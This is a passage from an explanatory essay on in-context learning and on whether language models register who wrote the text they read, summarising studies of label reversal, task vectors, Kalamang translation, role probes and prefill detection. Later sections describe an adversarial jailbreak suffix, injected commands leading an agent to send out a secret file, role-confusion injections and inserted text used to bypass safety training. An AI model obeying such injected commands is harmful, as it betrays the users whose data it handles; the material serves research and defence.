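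One experiment shows why the question is hard. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin. If the coin landed heads, Claude would solve a probability puzzle, and if it landed tails, Claude would write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. Claude had to continue the user's message, so it was not writing as the Assistant. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Over many versions of this test, the same model before post-training usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The preference plainly comes from training, as the activation view predicts, but it appeared in text that did not belong to the Assistant.

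A string of near-gibberish that Zou and colleagues found by automated search is more awkward for the Bayesian account. Adding it to a harmful request made models comply. Marks and colleagues doubt that a model treats the string as evidence of a compliant Assistant. They suggest that the string exploits a bug, much as getting an author drunk might change what a character does. The string is certainly a trigger, so the activation view seems right here even though the prompt does not work as evidence.

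### If a model can produce anything

*Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024) states the activation view in its boldest form: "All possible simulacra already exist in the simulator". But if almost every output has some prompt that would produce it, then a model has a disposition to do almost anything, and saying that a prompt activated a disposition explains nothing.

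The Bayesian formula does not avoid this problem by itself. We could invent a separate concept for every possible prompt and let each concept predict exactly the response the model gives. The formula would then fit any system, including one that executed its prompts as a database executes commands. The formula is informative about a particular model only if it uses a limited set of concepts whose probabilities come from training.

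Defenders of the activation view can reply that dispositions differ in strength. We call glass fragile because it breaks under little force, even though a steel bar will also break under enough. In the formula, a concept's strength is its starting probability. If each example in a prompt multiplies a concept's odds by ten, a concept that starts at one in ten needs about one example to reach a probability of about one half, while one that starts at one in a million needs six. Bigelow and colleagues fitted a version of the formula to real models' answers. They chose several personas, such as a psychopathic one, because they expected them to start with a low probability, and they used up to 128 examples to bring them out.

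Dispositions also differ in how many ordinary prompts trigger them. Ordinary injections worked far more often on one of the models Ye and colleagues tested than on the others, which matters to a developer choosing among these models.

A learned disposition also differs from a dictated output in how far it generalises. When a model prints an insult that a user has dictated, we learn almost nothing about its next reply. But if a model says the United States has 38 states because of its training on bird names, we can predict that its answers about medicine or transport will also be out of date, and then check.

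This reply defeats the objection if we measure the disposition separately from the behaviour it is meant to explain. If our only evidence for a strong disposition is the response itself, the explanation is circular. But if we estimate the disposition's strength from one set of prompts and use it to predict responses to others, the prediction could be wrong. Xie and colleagues' small models failed when prompts used concepts missing from training, and we would have no reason to expect that if every model were disposed to do everything.

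The reply weakens the activation view, because it makes activation a matter of degree. Training explains most of a rich and predictable response to a weak cue, as with Pangolin's German, but the user's contribution explains much more when the response appears only after a long and precise prompt. In the extreme case, the dictated insult, the model needed the ability to copy text, but the user supplied every word.

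It can also be hard to find out what a model had already learned. Xie and colleagues used artificial text partly because real language models are trained on such huge datasets that it is difficult to check whether a given task was included. When a large model seems to learn a new task from its prompt, a defender of the activation view can always suggest that its training data included something similar.

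## Whether a prompt can teach a model something new

Researchers have tested whether a model learns a task from its prompt or already knew it by designing prompts that its training is unlikely to have covered. Some labeled the examples with wrong or meaningless answers, so that ordinary knowledge of the task would not help. Others used a language with almost no presence on the internet.

### Recognising a task and learning one

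Suppose a prompt contains several film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by a review with no label. A model could recognise from the reviews and labels that it should judge whether the reviewer liked the film, which it learned to do in training. Or it could work out from the examples which reviews go with which label. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call the first ability task recognition and the second task learning.

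Task recognition does not depend on which label goes with which review. Pan and colleagues express this as an equation, in which x is the new review, y is a possible label for it, and xᵢ and yᵢ are the reviews and labels in the examples:

P(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = P(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

On the left, the model has the reviews paired with their labels, and on the right, it has the same reviews and labels as two separate collections. If the probabilities are equal, the model has learned nothing from the pairing. In task learning they differ, because the model learns a pairing that was not in its pre-training data.

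The activation view predicts that models mostly use the examples in a prompt to recognise tasks they already learned in training. If models can also learn new tasks from those examples, then whoever wrote the examples has supplied something that training did not.

### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues replaced the correct labels in prompts with random ones. They tested six models, ranging from 774 million weights to GPT-3's 175 billion. They ran each model in two ways, choosing either the most probable label for an input or the label that made the input most probable. Most prompts contained 16 examples, and the tests covered 26 datasets, but only six of these were used for the two largest models.

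Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice questions. Examples with labels that were always wrong were still usually much better than no examples. With GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, they preserved 97 per cent of the improvement from correctly labelled examples on multiple-choice questions, but lowered classification scores by nearly 10 points.

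Other features of the examples mattered more. Replacing the example inputs with sentences from an unrelated collection lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups that Min and colleagues examined closely. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. Most of the benefit of including examples disappeared when the prompt no longer paired inputs with labels.

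Min and colleagues concluded that these models did not learn new tasks from their prompts, if learning a task means capturing the link between inputs and labels. They accepted that the models did learn in a broader sense that includes adapting to the kind of input, the set of labels and the format. They also suggested that plain instructions, like examples, help a model recover an ability it already has. If so, in-context learning might fail on any task where the model has not already learned the link between inputs and labels.

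However, random labels are a weak test of learning. When a task has two labels, about half of the random ones are correct, so the prompt contains no consistent alternative to the ordinary labelling for a model to learn. Some effects were also larger than the averages, such as GPT-J's loss of nearly 14 points on a set of financial sentences.

### Reversed and meaningless labels

Reversed labels are a stricter test because they contain a consistent alternative to the usual labels. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues gave models 16 examples of each class and reversed some or all of the labels, so that negative reviews carried the label "positive". They scored the answers against the usual labels. A model that ignored the reversal would keep its normal score, while one that followed it perfectly would fall from, say, 80 per cent to 20.

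The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 per cent with ordinary labels to 22.5 per cent with all labels reversed, so most of its answers followed the prompt rather than the words' usual meanings. Smaller models kept giving ordinary answers. The original GPT-3 models dropped to about chance, but never clearly below it.

Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which are unrelated to the task. This reduced accuracy a lot in small models but very little in large ones. With these labels, the versions of Google's PaLM with 8 billion and 62 billion weights did no better than guessing at judging whether one sentence follows from another, while the version with 540 billion did much better.

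Another of their tests is harder to explain as recognition. Each example was a list of 16 random whole numbers between 1 and 1,000, and its label depended on which side of an undisclosed threshold the list fell. OpenAI's largest Codex model beat guessing by 19 points, and the smaller ones by no more than 9. The training text is very unlikely to contain this particular threshold, though it may well contain other problems of this type.

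Training still affected how far a prompt could overrule a familiar meaning. Flan-PaLM is PaLM with further training on tasks phrased as instructions. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, the smallest Flan-PaLM scored 9.6 points higher than the corresponding PaLM. But with all the labels reversed, no Flan-PaLM model fell below chance, while PaLM's accuracy fell to as low as 31 per cent. The prompts were the same, so the difference came from the weights. Further training need not have this effect, since text-davinci-002 had also been trained to follow instructions.

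Pan and colleagues measured recognition and learning separately on 16 classification datasets, using models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families. One set of prompts had correct labels, so both abilities could help, and another had random labels, so only recognition could. To isolate learning, the researchers replaced the labels in a third set with numbers, letters or symbols and removed any description of the task. They also drew a new pairing of labels and replacements for every prompt, because even "0" turned out to suggest "negative".

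With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat as models grew or examples were added. Recognition is apparently an easy skill, since even the smallest GPT-3, with 350 million weights, beat guessing by about 10 points after eight examples. With abstract labels, accuracy rose as models grew and as examples were added. The largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 examples to match their accuracy with correct labels. The gains were smaller on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

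These results explain why Min and colleagues found so little learning, since most of their experiments used 16 examples and models with 13 billion weights or fewer. The two abilities may also interfere with each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked both during pre-training and found that models did worse at in-context learning when the two competed more strongly.

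### How much evidence a new labelling needs

The activation view can explain models' adaptation to reversed labels by treating the reversed labelling as another latent concept with a low initial probability. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) argues that this adaptation is consistent with Bayesian learning, as Xie and colleagues' account would suggest.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose that, before any examples, a model gives the ordinary labelling odds of 99 to 1 over the reversed one. Suppose also that a labeller makes a mistake one time in ten. A hostile review marked "positive" then has a probability of 10 per cent under the ordinary labelling and 90 per cent under the reversed one, so each such example favours the reversed labelling by 9 to 1. After n examples, the odds of the reversed labelling against the ordinary one are:

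9ⁿ : 99

The reversed labelling starts with a probability of 1 per cent. One example raises it to about 8 per cent, two to 45 per cent and three to 88 per cent. Each example adds about 2.2 to the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that the labelling is reversed divided by the probability that it is not, but most of the rise in probability comes with the second and third examples.

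Wei and colleagues almost always found that the labels "foo" and "bar" were easier for models than reversed labels, and the same arithmetic explains why. Nothing in training connects "foo" with praise or with hostility, so the two possible pairings start out equally likely, and a single example of the same strength raises the probability of the right one to 90 per cent. The largest GPT-3 model could therefore learn abstract labels even though it could not follow reversed ones.

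Real models adapt to reversed labels less fully than the example suggests. In the example, ten reversed labels would give odds of about 35 million to 1, and the old meaning of the words would no longer matter. But *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that models usually did significantly worse with reversed labels than with ordinary ones, even with the largest number of examples tested. Later examples may affect a model less than earlier ones, or a model may identify the reversed rule but apply it badly.

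A concept with a starting probability of zero would be a more serious problem, because each example multiplies the concept's odds, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. If pre-training leaves some tasks at zero, a prompt that selects among concepts can't teach them, however many examples it includes.

Whether real models meet such cases depends on what we count as a concept. A language model gives every next token some probability above zero, so it never strictly rules out an answer. But it can still fail at a whole task, as the small models that Xie and colleagues trained did when prompts used concepts missing from their training text. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved that models can learn tasks efficiently from examples if the pre-training text is a mixture of those tasks. They concluded that in-context learning in this setting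 is more about identifying a task than learning it. But their setting assumes that the task was in the mixture.

More recent theory focuses on tasks outside the mixture. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, reserves the term "true" in-context learning for success on a task that was absent from pre-training. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) examines when models trained on only part of a space of tasks can handle the rest. Training on many similar tasks can produce a specialised method that works on new tasks only within the region the training covered. How far a model can go beyond its training tasks therefore depends partly on how varied they were.

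Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) describe another way around the problem in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*. A model that cannot select an unfamiliar task as a whole can still complete it if someone can break it into familiar steps. The model then needs to recognise only one step at a time, although errors accumulate across the steps. Reversed labelling could be a simple case, since a model that can judge a review and name the opposite of a word can do both steps.

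On this account, the model learns the parts in training, and the prompt may combine them in a new way. That is still a kind of teaching, just as a recipe can teach an experienced cook a new dish even if she has already mastered every technique in it.

### Internal codes for tasks

Other researchers have studied how the examples in a prompt affect a model's internal state. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a vector. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) tested whether one such vector could replace all the examples.

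One of their prompts was "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model completes with "Yellow". To extract a code for the task, they replaced "Corn" with another item, such as "Plum", and copied the vector for the last arrow at a middle layer. They then gave the model only "Corn →", without the examples, and inserted the copied vector at the same layer.

Across 18 simple tasks, including translation and naming capitals, this procedure kept about 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy the models had with examples in the prompt. Without the vector or the examples, they reached 10 to 20 per cent of it. When Hendel and colleagues gave a model examples of turning verbs into the past tense but inserted a vector for turning them into the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form 95 per cent of the time.

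Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced a similar code to a few attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. They gave a model examples with shuffled answers, then restored the normal output of one head at a time and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. For GPT-J, they chose the ten most influential of its 448 heads, averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task, and added the averages to get a "function vector".

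Adding this vector to a prompt with no examples raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent for GPT-J, and from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent for the much larger Llama 2 70B. These figures cover only questions that the models could answer when given ten examples. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary prose. After the phrase "When I think of the word" and a given word, GPT-J almost never continued with the word's opposite without the vector, but did so 68 per cent of the time with it.

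This is some of the best evidence for the activation view. A single vector that makes a model translate many different words into French is unlikely to contain all the French words, so they must come from the weights. Todd and colleagues say the vector "triggers the execution of a specific procedure" and compare it to a reference in a computer program, which names a function without containing its instructions.

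However, the models had almost certainly met these tasks in training, so the results don't show what happens with an unfamiliar one. Hendel and colleagues describe the same process as a learning algorithm that compresses the examples into one vector, which the later layers apply. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a weighted sum of the examples, but notes that the mechanism remains poorly understood. If this is right, a prompt could produce mixtures that match no single task from training. Todd and colleagues found that adding the vectors for simple tasks produces, to some extent, a vector for a combined task.

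The code may also be less localised than the ten heads suggest. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) extracts function vectors by a different method, which measures how far each head departs from its predicted average behaviour. For one task, only two of its ten heads were among those the older method had picked.

### New facts and a new language

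A prompt can easily supply a new fact. In *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024), a prompt states that Cxx1h lives in Kjheergg, both invented names, and then asks where Cxx1h lives. The model answers "Kjheergg" with near certainty. After further training, the same model sometimes answers with a different invented city, presumably because the training had linked the name to that city. What a model learned in training can therefore override a new fact in the prompt.

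Translation from an unfamiliar language is much more demanding for a model. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, by Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues, tests how well models translate between English and Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, using reference materials in the prompt. *Cartridges* (2025) describes these materials as a grammar of the language, a word list and 375 pairs of translated sentences. Claude 2 performed best of the models that Tanzer and colleagues first tested. It was given the word list, the sentences and a long extract from the grammar. Human performance was considerably better.

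Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, tested whether the models had learned Kalamang much as a student learns from a textbook. They split the grammar book into its translated examples, about 18,000 words, and its explanations, about 81,000 words. They tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which could take in the whole book at once, on 100 sentences and scored its translations with chrF++, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a reference in its characters and words.

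| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Word list | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Explanations from the book | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated examples from the book | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Whole book and 400 more sentence pairs | 43.7 | 46.1 |

The examples alone did as well as the whole book for translation into English and nearly as well for translation into Kalamang. When Aycock and colleagues arranged the examples more neatly, with a word-by-word analysis of each sentence, the book's lead in translation into Kalamang shrank to 0.7 points. The explanations alone also helped, but they mention many Kalamang words. Prompts that contained more of the test's vocabulary scored higher, and after controlling for this, the explanations gave no significant further advantage.

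Grammar helped more in other tasks. Aycock and colleagues replaced the long explanations with a compact list of the language's features, such as its rules of word order. Gemini was best at telling real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones when it had both this list and the examples. The combination was also slightly better for labelling the meaningful parts of words, with 46.1 per cent correct, against 45.4 for the examples alone and 40.1 for the whole book.

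*Back to School* (2024), which used grammar books for many languages, reported a gain that may not contradict these findings. Adding the grammar book to the word list and sentences raised the Kalamang-to-English translation score from 4.4 to 13.9, but lowered the English-to-Kalamang score from 13.2 to 12.2. The grammar book contains its own translated examples, so the gain may have come from them.

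The Kalamang tests are good evidence that a prompt can supply new content. Gemini's poor scores without the materials suggest that it knew little or no Kalamang, so the words it used correctly had to come from the prompt. Aycock and colleagues also trained a small translation model on the book's examples, changing its weights. That model scored 34.2 for translation into Kalamang, almost exactly the same as Gemini with the whole book in its prompt.

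The form of the material still mattered. People usually learn this kind of problem more efficiently when someone explains the examples, but Gemini gained very little from the explanations. Aycock and colleagues suggest that pairs of sentences may look more like the data used to train models to follow instructions than explanations do. If so, training determined which parts of the book the model could learn from. They tested models released in 2024, and newer ones may use explanations better.

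Researchers still use the test, but it becomes less conclusive if its contents spread online. *SIEVE* (2026) leaves out sample questions because a model trained on them would no longer be learning from the prompt.

### Familiar words in new places

A prompt can also change how a model represents words it already knows. Park and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, arranged common words on a grid or around a ring without regard to meaning, so "apple" might sit beside "car" on the grid. They then gave Llama 3.1 8B only a long sequence of these words. For the grid, they produced the sequence by moving at random from each word to a neighbouring one. For the ring, they used random pairs of neighbours.

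When the sequence was long enough, the model's internal vectors came to match the hidden layout, so that words from neighbouring points had similar vectors. Training had placed each word near words of related meaning, and the prompt partly replaced that arrangement with an arbitrary one. The training text is very unlikely to have contained the same words in the same grid. A defender of the activation view can say that the model had already learned to track which words occur together, but the particular layout came from the researchers.

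A model may still be unable to make much use of the new arrangement. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) repeated the experiment, including on a five-by-five grid. It measured whether neighbouring words moved closer together and whether distances between the vectors matched distances on the grid. Models usually formed the layout, though a few lost it again as the sequence grew longer. But they often could not apply it flexibly in other tasks, whereas a student who had learned the layout of a town could answer questions about it as well as guess the next street on a walk.

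### Context as a temporary change of weights

Training changes a model's weights and a prompt doesn't, which seems to mark a clear difference between learning and merely responding. Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, argue that a prompt can have the same effect as a change of weights. A layer in a language model multiplies its input by a table of weights, W. Suppose this input is the vector a when a question stands alone, and a′ when examples come before it. The output with the examples is then Wa′. The question alone would give the same output if we changed the weights as follows:

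Wa′ = (W + ΔW)a, where ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Here aᵀ is the vector a written as a row, and ‖a‖² is its squared length. Multiplying ΔW by a gives exactly W(a′ − a), the difference the examples made.

In a simplified case, this implicit change is the same as a step of ordinary training. Suppose a model predicts y by multiplying x by a number ω, and its prompt contains pairs of x and y. Dherin and colleagues show that reading the pairs is equivalent to one step of gradient descent, the standard method of training, which moves a weight in the direction that reduces the error. The new value is:

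ω − η Σᵢ (ωxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. If ω starts at 1, η is 0.1 and the prompt contains the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6), the step raises ω to 2. The prediction for x = 4 then goes from 4 to 8, which is closer to 12, the value that fits the pattern.

The general equation doesn't show that a model has learned something. Any change in a layer's input can be rewritten as a change in its weights, so the equation would also hold if the examples had only triggered a familiar skill. The weight change ΔW also depends on a, which depends on the question. Each question therefore has its own ΔW, which disappears when the prompt is removed, whereas training produces one set of weights for all later questions.

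The simplified case is more informative because ω can take any value and the model does not have to choose from a list of concepts. But the model is very simple. As Hendel and colleagues point out, earlier evidence that in-context learning resembles gradient descent came from models trained from scratch on problems such as linear regression. It was much less clear that large language models do the same with ordinary text.

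### Learning to learn from context

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, explain how training could produce an ability to learn. They distinguish an outer loop, in which training adjusts the weights over many documents, from an inner loop, in which the model uses the earlier part of one document to predict the rest. Whenever earlier text helps to predict later text, training rewards the model for using it. A model needs earlier text even to interpret some pronouns. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", the model has to combine information from several parts of the sentence to work out what "it" means.

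In Lampinen and colleagues' simplest example, a network receives a list of numbers and has to reproduce it after a delay. After enough training, it can do this with lists that were not in its training data. Training produced the ability to store and repeat a list, but could not have determined which list would come next. They regard following instructions, playing a role and learning from examples as richer forms of the same ability.

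The small effect of random labels and the success of function vectors favour activation, because the model already had the skill and the prompt only had to indicate it. Flan-PaLM's failure to follow reversed labels also favours activation, since further training had made the labels' familiar meanings harder to override. The undisclosed threshold, the Kalamang words and the arbitrary grid suggest that the prompt supplied new information, because the researchers could change the correct answer by changing the prompt, and the model had no other source for it.

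Pan and colleagues concede that even learning abstract labels might be an advanced form of task recognition, in which a model connects the pattern in a prompt with something from pre-training. But the recognised task would then have to be very general, such as continuing whatever pairing the examples contain. Such a general disposition explains why the model can learn from a prompt, but not what it learns. For example, training may explain Gemini's ability to look up "sor", the Kalamang word for fish, and use it in a sentence, but predicting that sentence would also require reading the prompt.

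## Whether a model registers that a text comes from someone else

The Kalamang word list came from outside the model, as does every web page an agent fetches. But a model receives only the text, so the text's source can affect the model's behaviour only if the prompt contains some sign of that source and the model responds to it.

How people respond to an instruction usually depends on who gave it. An accountant will treat a request to transfer funds as routine if it comes from her manager and as attempted fraud if it comes from a stranger. If a model makes no such distinction, a command may trigger the model's response without really instructing the model.

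### Moving an instruction to a different role

A simple test is to move an instruction from the system text to the user's message and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Ye and colleagues report that two 2025 studies, one by Zhang and colleagues and one by Geng and colleagues, swapped instructions between roles and often got the same output. Training can make a model more sensitive to role labels, as Wallace and colleagues found with GPT-3.5 Turbo. But *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025), also discussed by Ye and colleagues, found that a model trained to separate roles may instead rely on a passage's position in the prompt.

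These tests measure only output, so they can't show why moving an instruction made no difference. The model may not have registered the label, or it may have registered it but not followed the order of authority.

When a model resists an attack, its output also doesn't show whether it registered the tool label or only recognised a familiar trick. Ye and colleagues think current defences mostly depend on memorised attacks. As evidence, they cite Nasr and colleagues (2025), who found that human attackers could defeat nearly every defence in models with near-perfect scores on standard tests. They also cite Li and colleagues (2026), who found that models detect injections by shallow cues such as particular words.

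Memorisation causes problems even when it works, because a model that learns to distrust every request to upload a file will also distrust the user's genuine requests. Ye and colleagues add that this shifts control from the people with authority towards the model's own judgement of what to allow.

But an agent could also resist an attack without having memorised it or seen the right label, by noticing that uploading a file has nothing to do with summarising a page. OpenAI's example of the pasted article on productivity calls for this kind of judgement, because nothing in the label there indicates a problem.

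### Probes for roles

Ye and colleagues built role probes to find out what a model registers about the source of a text. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, the internal vectors it computes for each token. The researchers trained the role probes on ordinary web text, placing each passage under five labels in turn: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. Because the words were identical each time, the probes could learn only from the effect of the label. In real conversations, text with the user label also sounds like a user, so a probe might have learned to recognise the style and ignore the label.

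For each token, the probe gives every role a probability:

P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ_s exp(w_s · h + b_s)

Here h is the token's activation vector, and w_r and b_r are numbers the probe learns for role r. Dividing by the sum over all roles makes the probabilities add to one. A token's "user score" is the probability the probe gives to the user role, and a passage's user score is the average over its tokens.

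Ye and colleagues first tried the probes on a short conversation about growing tomatoes, using gpt-oss-20b. With the correct labels, the model's reasoning had an average reasoning score of 85 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for the user's messages and 5 per cent for the model's replies. When the researchers removed all the labels, the reasoning still scored 83 per cent, even though the probes had learned only from labels. When they put the whole conversation under the user label, the reasoning again scored 85 per cent, and its user score was 2 per cent.

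They then tested four models on 200 conversations that began with messages from real users. Each model wrote its own replies, so that the test would measure its response to its own style. This time they put everything under the tool label, which an injected command on a web page would also have. The table gives the user score for the users' messages and the assistant score for the models' replies.

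| Model | Users' messages, user label | Users' messages, tool label | Model's replies, assistant label | Model's replies, tool label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 96.8% | 85.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 92.7% | 90.4% |

The scores fell only slightly under the tool label, whereas they would have been close to zero if labels determined how a model represents a role. The tool score of the users' messages never exceeded 20 per cent. The pattern was similar throughout the models' layers.

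Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", meaning in the model's internal representations. Their method supports a slightly weaker claim. They accepted a probe only if it could identify the labels on unseen web text, so the activations must carry some information about the label, but style overrides it when the two conflict. An encyclopaedia article under the tool label may therefore register as tool output, while a sentence on the same page that sounds like a user's request does not. This is probably because style and label almost always agree in post-training conversations, so a model rarely has to learn which of them matters.

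A passage's position can also mislead a model. In gpt-oss-20b, the system score depended mostly on where a passage appeared. When the researchers removed the labels from conversations and shuffled the turns, text near the beginning had a system score approaching 100 per cent. A real system message with the correct label, inserted 100 tokens into the sequence, scored about 5 per cent. This could explain why moving an instruction between the system and user roles often has no effect, but the researchers tested only one model, and they note that developers train models on system messages in very different ways.

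### From confusion to compliance

A probe's score matters for the dispute over prompts only if it is related to behaviour. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 more trials in which gpt-oss-20b, acting as an agent, encountered a hidden command to send out a secret file. The command was always the same, but the text around it varied, sometimes attributing the command to the user. The agent complied 2 per cent of the time when the command's user score was in the lowest band and 70 per cent of the time when it was in the highest. The researchers measured the score before the agent wrote anything in response.

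The user score still predicted compliance when the researchers controlled for the role that the surrounding text claimed. They included this control because text that attributes a command to the user might be more persuasive, whatever its effect on the score. In their logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of compliance, the score's coefficient was 6.01. A rise in the score from 30 to 60 per cent would therefore add 1.8 to the log-odds and multiply the odds of compliance by about six. For example, a 10 per cent chance of complying would become about 40 per cent.

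The probes also had some success on 160 prompts that contained no attack but had incompatible instructions in the system and user messages. The ratio between the system and user scores predicted which instruction the model would follow with an AUC of 0.74. That means a randomly chosen case in which the model followed the user's instruction would rank above a randomly chosen case in which it didn't 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Prompt length had an AUC of only 0.59. Ye and colleagues designed their reworded injections to exploit the same confusion, and these worked far more often than ordinary injections.

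All four models in the probe experiments have between 20 and 120 billion weights, and the largest commercial models may represent roles differently. A linear probe also assumes that each role corresponds to a direction in the model's activations. Ye and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that labels, style and explicit claims about the source all move the activations in the same direction, and that the probe's scores predict behaviour.

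There has been little independent testing so far. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) adapted the probes to a Qwen model and a Gemma model and measured how strongly untrusted text registered as system text. The scores were somewhat informative about attacks, with AUCs between 0.63 and 0.82, but the paper calls this part of its work exploratory.

It is harder to show that role confusion causes compliance. In the injection trials, the researchers changed the user score by changing the words around the command, and those words could have affected the agent in other ways. A more direct test would keep the text fixed and change only the activations. Researchers have done this to study a related question, whether a model can tell its own words from words someone else inserted.

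### Words that the model did not choose

Software that uses a language model can often write the beginning of the model's reply, or a whole earlier reply. The inserted words are labeled as the assistant's, and the model continues from them as if it had produced them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) showed several versions of Claude a sentence and asked which word came to mind, but inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the answer. He then asked each model whether it had meant to say that word. The models usually answered that it was an accident.

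The model could give this answer by rereading the conversation and noticing that "bread" was an odd reply. But it might also compare the inserted word with what it was about to say, since it keeps the results of its earlier calculations, including some representation of its planned reply. To separate the two explanations, Lindsey used activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations instead of changing its prompt. He found a direction for "bread" by recording the activations for the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. He added this direction to the activations for the original sentence, just before the forced answer.

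Claude Opus 4.1 now often accepted the word as its own, and in one case made up a reason why it had thought of bread. The text of the conversation had not changed, so rereading it could not explain the different answer. Lindsey repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Adding the direction for a different word did not have this effect, nor did adding the matching direction after the forced answer instead of before it. The model apparently checked the word against an earlier internal state. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the strongest effect, and many other models showed a weaker one.

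*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports a similar result with a different method. Researchers asked a model an open question, then replaced its stored calculations for the question with those for a more specific version, such as one about haggis. If the model had freely chosen another topic, it now wrongly reported that someone had inserted the beginning of its answer. Conversely, when the researchers inserted an answer about the specific topic and changed the stored calculations to match, the model no longer reported the insertion.

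It is less clear what the model detects. In another test, Lindsey told Claude that he might inject a concept into its activations, then asked whether it noticed one. Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials, and never reported a concept when he had injected nothing. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated this test with large open models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. They found that a model can detect that something is unusual even when it can't reliably identify the concept, and that it tends to guess common, concrete concepts.

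*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models can detect such changes but questions whether they do so by representing their own states. A model might only be sensitive to irregularity and report it when asked. The same doubt applies to the word "bread", since a model could disown a word that fits badly with an earlier state without having any idea of another author. But the poor fit would still give the model a sign of an outside source that doesn't depend on labels and would be hard to fake for someone who controls only the inserted words.

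This ability seems to depend on training. Macar, a lead researcher on a study of injected concepts in open models, reports that it is absent before post-training and strongest when the model writes as the Assistant. Lindsey suggests that a check on inserted words would be useful to a model after post-training, because people often insert words to get around safety training and developers train models to resist this. He also stresses that the abilities he found are unreliable and that their mechanisms may be narrow.

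### Noticing an inserted answer or argument

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, used insertions that were longer and more plausible than a random word, which is easy to disown. They wrote 1,527 questions about harmless preferences, such as whether the model would choose independent games or blockbusters, and kept those that a model answered the same way across seven wordings. They then inserted text that favoured the other answer into the model's reasoning, the beginning of its reply, or an earlier turn of the conversation.

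The experiments measured whether the model said, when asked, that the text was not its own, and whether it went back to its usual answer. Claude Opus 4.5 denied writing 9 to 35 per cent of the insertions, depending on their position, and never denied writing its own text. More explicit questioning raised the highest rate to 95 per cent for inserted reasoning. Most of the other models did little better than chance.

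A model could recognise inserted text and still follow it. When Wang and colleagues inserted the beginning of a reply, Opus 4.5 disowned the text but kept to the inserted preference in 28 per cent of cases. When they inserted an earlier turn, it claimed the text as its own but returned to its usual preference, also in 28 per cent of cases. Rewriting the reasoning in another model's style made Anthropic's models much more likely to disown it, but had little consistent effect on their final answers. Whether a model returned to its usual answer depended mainly on whether the inserted text contradicted its preference.

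We would expect this second response if the model had a learned preference that the inserted text failed to overcome. The model could respond this way without recognizing another author, so the response supports the activation view more than the idea that models keep track of sources.

In longer tasks, models relied on some superficial signs. Opus 4.5 identified its own work well on programming tasks but was close to chance on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Some models were more likely to claim work that had succeeded. In one case, the testing software had added hidden formatting marks to GPT-5.2's messages, and Opus 4.5 cited these marks as a reason to disown the messages. In a further test with 14 models, Wang and colleagues replaced some assistant turns and asked each model to continue. Only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 remarked on the change without being asked, and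 they rarely did.

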